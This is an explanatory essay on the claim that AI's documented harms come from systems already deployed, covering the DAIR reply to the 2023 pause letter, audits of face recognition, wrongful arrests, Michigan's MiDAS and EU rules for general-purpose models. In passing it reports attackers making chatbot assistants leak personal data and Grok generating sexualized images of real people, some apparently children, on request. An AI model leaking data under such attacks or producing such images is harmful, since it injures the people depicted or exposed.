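# The argument that AI's realized harms come from systems already in use

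## What did the scholars claim in answer to the call for a pause?

In the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence, some argue that AI's realized harms come from systems that companies and public agencies have already deployed, and that regulators should address these harms before turning to machines nobody has built. A realized harm is damage that has already happened to people and that someone can document, as opposed to a risk of future damage. A deployed system is any AI product or tool in actual use on people or by them, from a chatbot with millions of users to a modest automated decision system, which is software that scores, ranks or decides about people, say in a benefits office or a police department.

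The best-known version of the argument dates from 31 March 2023, when four scholars, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter cited the scholars' own research in its first footnote.

### The letter and the paper it cited

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments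 to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Companies could keep existing products on the market.

FLI's stated reason for the pause was a race between labs to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. Its letter posed four questions about the danger. Two were about propaganda flooding information channels and the automation of jobs, both of which had arguably begun. The other two asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilization. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, liability for harm caused by AI, and a system of audits, meaning structured tests of how a system behaves and what its effects are. These proposals got less attention than the pause.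 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk signed the letter, which had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

FLI opened its letter by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and the first work it cited in support was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper asked whether language models, programs trained to predict strings of text, were getting too big. (Mitchell is listed as a co-author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell".) Bender, Gebru and their colleagues warned that training such models uses a lot of energy, and that the people climate change hits first seldom benefit from them. For example, nobody was making comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. They also argued that text scraped from the web overrepresents the views of people who already hold power, and that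 developers were collecting more of it than they could document. The paper's name comes from their last main warning, that a language model strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning, and that readers who mistake its fluent output for the words of an accountable person can come to harm. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them".

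None of these dangers requires an intelligent machine. The arrest involved a mistranslated short phrase. Bender and colleagues denied that language models understand language, so their paper is an odd source to cite for a sentence about systems with human-competitive intelligence.

### The reply of 31 March

The four published their answer through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after her time at Google. In a 2023 interview with the Ford Foundation, she said that Google had fired her and that she had led its Ethical AI team with Mitchell, who had started the team. Mitchell was chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, though some reports wrongly said she worked at DAIR.

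At the top of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four scholars wrote that "so-called AI" is already doing real damage, and they blamed it on the "people and corporations deploying automated systems". They asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices.

They then listed the harms they meant, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduced the list. The first is the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to create products that profit a handful of companies. The second is the spread of synthetic media (machine-generated text, images and sound), which in their view both reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information people rely on. The last is the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens social inequities.

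This list covers more than the word "deploying" suggests, because a company gathers its data and pays some of its lowest-paid workers while it is still building a model. The four said that responsibility lies with both the developer, which builds a model, and the deployer, which puts it to a particular purpose, though these are often the same company.

The four scholars returned to responsibility in criticizing FLI's vocabulary. They argued that talk of "digital minds" exaggerates what automated systems can do and deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. They expected this to make users trust the output of systems like ChatGPT when they should check it. They also expected people to attribute agency to the product instead of the company, which would make them less likely to ask who built it, on what data, and who chose to release it. The four wrote that accountability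 lies with the builders, not the artifacts. So the statement already addressed developers, although its headline mentioned only deployment.

The most personal part of the statement is its criticism of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The four called FLI a longtermist organization and tied it to a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonize space and create trillions of digital people. They were not surprised that such a group had written the letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, made a related point in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. In Torres's telling, longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that rivals the best humans at almost any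 task) as humanity's savior, billionaires and companies had taken up the idea, and now the same people were frightened by the speed of its development. That may well explain where the letter came from, but it doesn't settle whether the letter was right. People who expect humans to lose control of AI within the lifetime of those now living can also worry about it without being longtermists.

FLI had asked for institutions to cope with the disruption "that AI will cause", and for a chance for society "to adapt". The four scholars rejected the idea that people have a duty to adjust to whatever a privileged few decide to build. They described the race toward larger models as a series of profit-driven decisions, "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". I think this is their deepest objection to a pause, since a pause changes the speed of development but lets the same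 companies choose its direction.

According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the scholars agreed with "a number of recommendations" in the letter, such as systems for tracing and watermarking synthetic media. They said they had proposed these themselves in 2021, which slightly overstates what they did, since their paper raises watermarking only as a question near its end. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful proposals. They also agreed that it was time to act, but on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of the companies.

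Other groups repeated the call for regulation. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the research institute Data & Society, referred readers to the DAIR statement for a list of harms and asked for enforceable rules based on rights. It suggested starting from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five nonbinding principles that the White House had issued in October 2022.

### The exchange around it

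Many people disliked the letter for reasons the four DAIR authors did not share. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted the early criticism into five kinds, including the fear that China would race ahead and the view that no industry will agree to stop making money. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that only governments could enforce a moratorium, which he thought would set a terrible precedent, whereas the DAIR authors wanted governments to do more.

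The same day, Mitchell told Reuters, for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took questionable ideas for granted in a way that benefited FLI's supporters, and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserve to be taken seriously. Of the footnote, he said, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." The citation looks weak even by that standard, because it supports the sentence about human-competitive intelligence.

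The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave a better answer on the substance in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), also dated 31 March. Its staff wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" create harms such as discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers. They listed measures against these harms that FLI had supported, including the EU's AI Act, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". They answered Mitchell's question about GPT-4 by saying that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. They acknowledged that they might be wrong about AGI, but added that the implications for society were profound if they were right.

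Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, made a criticism similar to the DAIR statement. She said that FLI's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". She was worried about the dominance of Google and Microsoft, creative workers losing their jobs, and companies overselling their products.

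The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave the most detailed version, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They went through FLI's questions and set a present problem beside each speculative one:

- Where FLI feared floods of deliberate propaganda, they pointed to careless use. The news site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.
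- Where FLI feared the end of all jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
- Where FLI feared a loss of control over civilization, they pointed to security holes through which an attacker could make a chatbot-based assistant leak personal data.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a pause could work, because know-how was widespread, costs were falling, and a compressed model in the class of GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor from 2020, already ran on an ordinary laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for different uses, such as search engines and medical tools. That would regulate AI at the application layer, the stage at which someone puts a finished model to a specific use. In April, AI Now and its allies asked the EU to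 put duties on developers too.

The researchers FLI had cited disagreed about the letter. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by it and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected to the use of her work, though that work was about existential threats. She had argued that present-day AI could already make nuclear war or climate change harder to manage by influencing people's decisions, even without human-level intelligence.

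### An argument older than chatbots

Very little of this was new in 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016) had argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. They wrote that autonomous systems were already in use in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people. Crawford was also the lead author of that year's AI Now report, so the 2023 argument can be traced fairly directly to this earlier work.

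Their examples were prediction programs, not chatbots. Chicago used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that those people were more likely to become police targets, and that crime did not fall. Another program, meant to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia, advised sending asthma patients home. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who needed further care. Researchers found this error in a model, which is weaker evidence than a record of injured patients. But it shows how a program can learn to make dangerous recommendations from records shaped by an institution's routine, even when its calculations are correct.

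Crawford and Calo asked for "social-systems analysis", a study of a system's possible effects on all parties, from conception and design through deployment and regulation. They wanted it to cover whether to build the system at all. But they granted that AI would not necessarily make worse decisions than people do.

### Four claims in one argument

The DAIR statement is short and angry, and it runs together four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

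The harm claim is that AI's documented harms come from deployed systems and the organizations behind them. It rests on the statement's first sentence, about the acts of people and corporations. On a weak reading, the claim is almost true by definition, because a machine that does not exist yet cannot have caused harm. It becomes interesting when we ask how much harm has occurred and who is to blame. We can investigate those questions using audits and court records of the kind that Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, has worked with.

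The priority claim is that regulation should put these harms first. It appears in the statement's second sentence and in the closing call to focus on exploitative practices. This is a judgment about what to do, which the harm claim alone does not establish. Defending it also requires explaining how present, certain damage weighs against uncertain and perhaps much larger damage later, and why a legislature could not work on both. Future of Life Institute staff accepted most of the harm claim but still wanted their pause.

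The four also claimed that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms, writing that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias and apocalypses. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote more bluntly in AI Snake Oil that science-fiction worries "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources, though they gave no figures for either. The claim could be checked against newspaper coverage, research budgets and parliamentary time, and it doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe is a real danger.

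The scholars' claim about capability was that the powerful AI feared in 2023 was imaginary or hype. They referred to "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" and charged that FLI's language inflates what machines can do. This could mean that the systems of March 2023 were not minds, or that nothing like the systems FLI feared was coming. The first could be true even if the second is false. The second matters more here because FLI had asked for a pause on models stronger than any then on sale.

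The claim that systems already in use cause harm would hold even if the scholars were wrong to call the feared systems imaginary. The man whom police arrested over a mistranslated greeting was wronged whatever machines came later. The claim that present harms should come first is more vulnerable. It is easy to defend if the feared systems are imaginary, because there is then nothing to weigh against present harm. Otherwise, it needs a further argument, for instance that present harms are certain, that they fall on people with little power to resist, or that the rules which address them would also restrain the more capable systems.

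## What is the evidence that deployed systems cause harm?

Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, has done a lot to make it possible to check whether deployed systems cause harm. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that many deployed AI products do not work, and that even AI's critics had overlooked this. In one of their examples, a tenant-screening tool flagged Davone Jackson with a false arrest record. He lost his chance at low-income housing and lived in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year.

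### Products that do not work

The researchers started from a public spreadsheet, crowdsourced from journalists, of more than 800 incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was claimed to be AI or "data-driven" and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They labelled each case by the cause of the failure, merged the labels into four classes, and illustrated the classes with well-known cases from the press and academic work.

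| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Nothing in the data bears on the prediction | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software in 2020 to infer criminality from a face |
| | The necessary data do not exist | Predictive policing needs accurate records of where crimes occur, but police records partly reflect where officers patrol |
| Engineering failures | Poor design | A testing company used voice recognition to accuse tens of thousands of students of cheating |
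| | Careless execution | Idaho built a formula for disability benefits after throwing out two-thirds of its records as faulty |
| | Missing safeguards | A wave of the hand could accidentally switch off a Nest smoke alarm |
| Failures after deployment | Fragility | Google, asked what to do during a seizure, returned a list of things not to do |
| | Attack | 3D-printed masks can fool face-detection systems |
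| | Unforeseen use | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failures | False claims | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that accountants mostly did by hand |
| | Sale for the wrong purpose | Amazon marketed face recognition to police with settings it later called too lax for police work |

The voice-recognition case shows how large such a failure can be and how hard it is to measure. In 2014, BBC journalists found that some foreign students in Britain were paying others to sit their English exams. The testing company, ETS, then ran voice recognition on the test recordings and classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas before asking any expert about the quality of the evidence. Experts later estimated the method's error rate at between 1 and 30 percent. If those rates apply to the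 roughly 34,000 invalid results, ETS wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,000 students.

Raji and her co-authors think we should ask whether a system works before we ask whether it is ethical. People have to weigh a working product's harms against its benefits, and may disagree about both, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and shouldn't be on the market. Many critics don't ask whether the system works. Fairness researchers often look for a compromise between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the system was accurate before they added fairness constraints. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can tell good candidates from bad ones.

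This argument is useful, partly because regulators can act on it without settling deep questions about values. But the study is a collection of failures, so it can't show how common failure is, even though it opens with "Deployed AI systems often do not work". Malfunction also doesn't account for all harm. Accurate face recognition would make it easier for a government to track its opponents. Most of the harms on the DAIR statement's list, such as the taking of data and the concentration of power, come from products that work well enough to sell.

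Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", because a machine has to work before it can work too well. This part of their argument is weaker, because a botched benefits formula in Idaho is very little evidence of what the most capable models can do.

Raji made the case to a wider public in October 2023, in an essay for *The Atlantic*, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*. The month before, she had attended the US Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting where senators heard from technology executives, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and a smaller number of critics. She wanted lawmakers to start with the systems already affecting people and the people those systems had failed.

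### From a false match to a jail cell

Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, is one of the people Raji and her co-authors name. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, says in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face-recognition match. The lawsuit makes it possible to trace each step, though the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) is written from his side.

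In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security video was dim, and the thief wore a hat and never looked straight at the camera. Police sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned the photo from Williams's expired driver's license as a possible match. The search did not return his current license photo, which suggests the match was weak.

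A detective then put Williams's current photo in an array with five others and showed it to a security consultant who worked for the store. She had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same video, and police had already told her that their lead came from face recognition. She picked Williams. The detective asked for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate any of this. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside the city at the time of the theft, and the detective never checked where he had been.

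On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in an overcrowded cell, sleeping on bare concrete, and left with the charge still pending.

The software played a small part in this. Face recognition programs turn a face into a numerical code, compare it with the codes in a database and list the closest ones, with a score for each. They do not establish that anyone on the list is the right person. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said that the technology used alone would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time, and called the detective's work "sloppy". The department had no policy on face recognition when it ran the search. The case therefore supports the claim that deployed systems cause harm, which emphasizes the people who use them. It gives less support to the idea that better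 software alone would have prevented the harm.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on a face match or on a photo lineup that comes directly from one. The police also agreed to review their face-recognition cases from 2017 to 2023. Williams told reporters he would prefer that police not use the technology at all. The ACLU, which represented him, describes the new rules as the best in the nation in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), but calls police use of the technology in any form "deeply problematic".

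Detroit's rules don't apply to police elsewhere. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps at home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after face-recognition software picked her out from billions of photographs scraped from the internet. She was in jail for more than five months, until 24 December, although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The maker of the software said that trained officers must corroborate any match independently. Police in West Fargo admitted to "a few errors". In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Vagle uses her case to argue that such tools encourage officers to defer to the software instead of using their own judgment, and then make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If he is right, telling officers to treat a match as only a lead will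 not help much unless someone checks that they do.

### What the face audits found

Years before the DAIR statement, Timnit Gebru helped produce some of the best measurements of bias in commercial AI. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, with the first three types counted as lighter and the last three as darker. They ran the test in April and May 2017. The figures are the share of faces in each group that a program got wrong.

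| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company could have cited the figures in the bottom row as evidence that its product was ready. The portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed members with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern.

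In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 percent. The named companies might have been updating their products anyway, so this doesn't prove that public embarrassment caused the improvement. But Microsoft said it had changed its training data and its testing, and the gap between named and unnamed companies is what one would expect if the audit had worked.

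These numbers are now out of date, and guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying a suspect. The best evidence on identification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' algorithms on large sets of photographs. In a 2019 report that Williams's lawyers cited, NIST found that false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. The rates differed between countries by up to a factor of 100. In NIST's continuing tests, the best algorithms now find the right person among millions of good photographs more than 99 percent of the time, but many products still have different false match rates for different groups.

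Wrongful arrests continue despite better algorithms because police often search with bad pictures, as they did in Detroit, and because the collections they search keep growing. If a program wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons, a search of a billion photographs will produce about a thousand false matches. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the collection, every match is false.

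### Michigan's fraud detector

Face matches harm people one at a time, but a government that automates decisions about everyone who claims a benefit can make the same mistake thousands of times before anybody notices. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Raji and colleagues put the number of false accusations at over 20,000. One of the accused, Brian Russell, who had two young children, had to file for bankruptcy. The state cleared him two years later.

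Later reviews found more errors. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) reports that the program made 40,195 fraud findings on its own and that 85 percent of them, about 34,000, were wrong, an error rate that is hard to defend. Agency staff took some part in the decision in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those findings were wrong. These figures allow a rare comparison between a program and something closer to the human process. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but still terrible. The comparison isn't clean, because staff may have been working from the program's suspicions, and the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty.

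### Incident counts and generative AI

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before, and 362 in 2025. The increase may partly reflect that far more people were using AI in 2025 than in 2023, and that more journalists were looking for stories about it. The counts also don't measure the amount of harm, because a list of this kind can treat all of MiDAS as a single incident and give one passenger's dispute with an airline the same weight.

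One of the better documented disputes over a chatbot involved Air Canada. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a way of shifting blame that DAIR had warned about, and it rejected the idea.

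A much bigger case began at the end of 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't measure how many real people the images humiliated, since some may have shown invented figures or consenting adults. Grok had not malfunctioned in Raji's sense, because it did what its users asked and its developer had made that possible.

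### Compared with what?

The individual cases show that the harms are real and that some are severe. We can't use them to estimate how often deployed systems harm people, because nobody records the searches that led police to the right suspect or the claims that a program handled correctly. That estimate requires tests that count every case. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, describes two such tests. Toronto used a program in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. Its developer claimed 90 percent accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the program. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a 2021 study found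 that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Even these figures don't show whether the systems made things worse. A beach program that misses most unsafe days might still do better than the inspectors it replaced, or much worse. Police arrested innocent people because of mistaken witnesses long before they had face recognition. Finding out whether a system made things worse requires knowing how people did without it, ideally in the same place and at the same time.

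Breast cancer screening in Sweden is one of the few areas where researchers have done this properly. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results of a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Some had their mammograms read by radiologists with the help of AI, and the rest by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, against 73.8 percent without, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

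The trial doesn't contradict the harm claim, which is about where AI's harms come from, not whether they outweigh its benefits. But it counts against treating deployment itself as the problem, because radiologists would have missed some cancers if regulators had kept AI out of Swedish screening. The trial also strengthens Raji's argument in a way, since the sepsis tool and the mammography system are both medical AI, and only testing could have shown a hospital which one to buy. Medicine's strict habits of evaluation make AI's successes visible, and Raji and colleagues noted that these habits are also part of why AI's failures are most visible in health care.

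In some cases the harm is certain but AI's role in it is disputed. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which helped it hit more than 1,000 targets in one day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision.

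Those accounts could all be true. An old map can mislead an officer with or without software, and software can also lead an officer to check the map less carefully. Amodei's point about the human decision doesn't settle whether software contributed, because humans also made every decision that put Robert Williams in a cell. Williams's lawyers could question the detectives under oath and obtain the department's files, but as of 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab.

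## Why did AI Now and its allies ask the EU to regulate general-purpose models?

In April 2023, weeks after DAIR's statement on the pause letter, AI Now and DAIR asked the EU to put legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that people can adapt to many uses. The duties would apply before anyone had settled on a use. AI Now and DAIR rejected the more obvious policy of regulating only harmful uses by police departments, benefits agencies and companies, because they thought that some of the harm begins with the developer's choices and that nobody further down the chain can fully undo it.

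### AI Now's program

The same month, AI Now published a long report, *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*. Several of the institute's people had just finished advising the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and ChatGPT had come out in their last month there. AI Now saw the core problem as the concentration of economic and political power in a few technology companies. Only those companies had enough data and computing power to build large models. AI Now described start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rented servers from the large companies and mostly hoped to be bought by one of them.

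In a chapter on large models, the AI Now Institute described "pathologies of scale": discrimination, privacy and security problems, environmental damage, and Big Tech's control of a technology that few others could afford. One estimate put the computing cost of training PaLM, a Google language model, at $20 million. Much of the chapter restates the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, and its main addition is a discussion of the law. AI Now argued that legislators could build on existing law, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was helping the industry delay enforcement. The FTC could already act against a company whose chatbot caused substantial injury or whose advertising exaggerated what the product could do. Italy's privacy regulator had just banned ChatGPT under data protection law.

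AI Now also called for new rules under the heading "Regulate ChatGPT, BARD, and other large-scale models" (Bard was Google's chatbot). It wanted developers to document their data and design choices, and it opposed exempting any model from the law for being general-purpose. More broadly, it argued that companies should have to show that their products are not doing harm, much as makers of food and medicine do, rather than leave the public to find the damage afterwards.

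AI Now put present harms first, but it also wanted regulators to examine harms "before they happen". This position was closer to FLI's than the angry exchange over the pause letter suggests. They differed over what a company should have to prove. FLI was mostly concerned with control over very capable systems, and AI Now with discrimination, privacy and market power.

Two later papers developed the program. In August 2023, AI Now and two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC, published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework for lawmakers who did not want to rely on companies' good intentions. Its principles were to enforce existing laws at once, to prefer simple prohibitions to complicated procedures, and to make companies prove at each stage of a system's life that it is not harmful. In September, AI Now's *Computational Power and AI* extended the argument about concentration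 to the chips and data centers that large models depend on.

### The gap in the Commission's draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The draft attached its main duties, such as documentation, to high-risk systems, which it defined by their use (for example, sorting job applications). A language model has no fixed use, so its developer could sell it without taking on those duties. The developer would become responsible only by substantially adapting the model for a high-risk purpose, which its customers usually do instead.

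By the end of 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted developers to carry some duties as well. But it left the details to the Commission and exempted developers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. The European Parliament was still working out its position when Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023) set out what they wanted in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now led the work with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR and three others, and according to AI Now, more than 50 others signed it.

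### The five points

Gebru and her co-authors began with the definition of GPAI. They warned against writing a law about chatbots just because chatbots were in the news, and they wanted the definition to include face recognition, machine translation, speech recognition, and even "complicated statistical models" that someone could adapt to predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits.

They then argued that GPAI models carry risks of their own, however people later use them. Models had produced hate speech against minorities, and had memorized and repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Products built on a model can inherit such defects. Suppose a company trains a language model on web text that includes private medical records and many sentences in which engineers are men. Another company then adapts the model to score and summarize job applications. If an employer buys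 this tool, a woman who applies for an engineering job may get a lower score than a man with the same record, and a summary could include a stranger's medical details.

The maker of the hiring tool can test for bias by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's name. If the scores differ, it will struggle to find out why, because it has never seen the training data. It is even less likely to find the memorized records, since it doesn't know whose to look for. The developer could investigate both problems, but the Commission's draft put almost all the legal duties on the maker of the tool.

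A company that builds a tool on a general-purpose model can prevent some of these harms itself. A tool that gives only a score can't recite anyone's medical history, and its maker can adjust it until the paired applications score alike. Gebru and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that harms like these "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". But if the repairs are left to toolmakers, every company that builds on the model has to make them, with less information than the developer has. The face audits described earlier support this part of the argument, because when Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their programs, they could improve them for all their customers.

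Third, Gebru and her colleagues argued that regulation should therefore cover the whole product cycle, including data collection and model testing. Otherwise, developers could profit from a distant use of their model without taking responsibility for it. Fourth, they criticized the Council's escape clause. They compared a disclaimer in the instructions to website privacy notices, which rarely tell users much about what happens to their data. The disclaimer would leave smaller companies downstream liable for decisions that only the developer had made.

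Finally, they asked legislators not to write narrow tests into the law. A face recognition program can score well on a benchmark and still perform much worse for racial minorities. For language models, there was hardly any agreement on what to measure. They wanted rigorous checks before release, thorough documentation, and a say for civil society and independent researchers in setting the standards.

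This fits the claim that AI's documented harms come from deployed systems. Gebru and her colleagues argued from damage that models had already done, included simple statistical tools that no one fears will take over the world, and held companies that apply a model accountable for the context in which they use it. But they wanted more than regulation of uses alone, the policy that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had come close to in their reply to the pause letter. They also argued that nobody can foresee every use of an adaptable model, so the model itself should be regulated before new problems appear. FLI could have made this argument from future risk, and it had published its own broad definition of GPAI for the same law the previous November.

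### Engler and the software industry

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought duties on developers would not work. Engler (2022) pointed out in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that one language model might search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays or detect abusive comments. Even a carefully built model may be unfair in one of these jobs, and good design can't settle whether anyone should automate the job at all. The rules would also cover trivial uses, such as an image generator that recommends clothes.

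He proposed that developers who sell a model for high-risk uses should have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. Most developers offered access only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. They charged by the amount of data, which discouraged thorough testing. A customer with its own copy could test the model as much as it liked and then take full responsibility for the result.

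This would help the maker of the hiring tool a good deal, and it already puts a substantial duty on the developer. Its weakness is the transfer of responsibility, because a model does not come with a readable list of what it has memorized, and a small company may not have the staff to find out. The AI Now Institute, which cited Engler's article, replied that the debate had become an unhelpful choice between developers and users, when each should have different duties at different stages. Engler admitted that his plan would not stop people from using models to make fake pornography or disinformation, and might make that problem slightly worse.

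The software industry wanted general-purpose AI (GPAI) left out of the law. In September 2022, ten industry groups led by BSA, a trade association of software companies, said that including it would place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and severely affect open-source development in Europe (BSA, 2022). About fifteen associations repeated the objection in September 2023 (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*). AI Now answered that the industry was confusing open-source software, a term with a definite meaning in licensing, with products that are only open to customers. GPT-4, for example, was open to customers, but OpenAI had not disclosed even its size.

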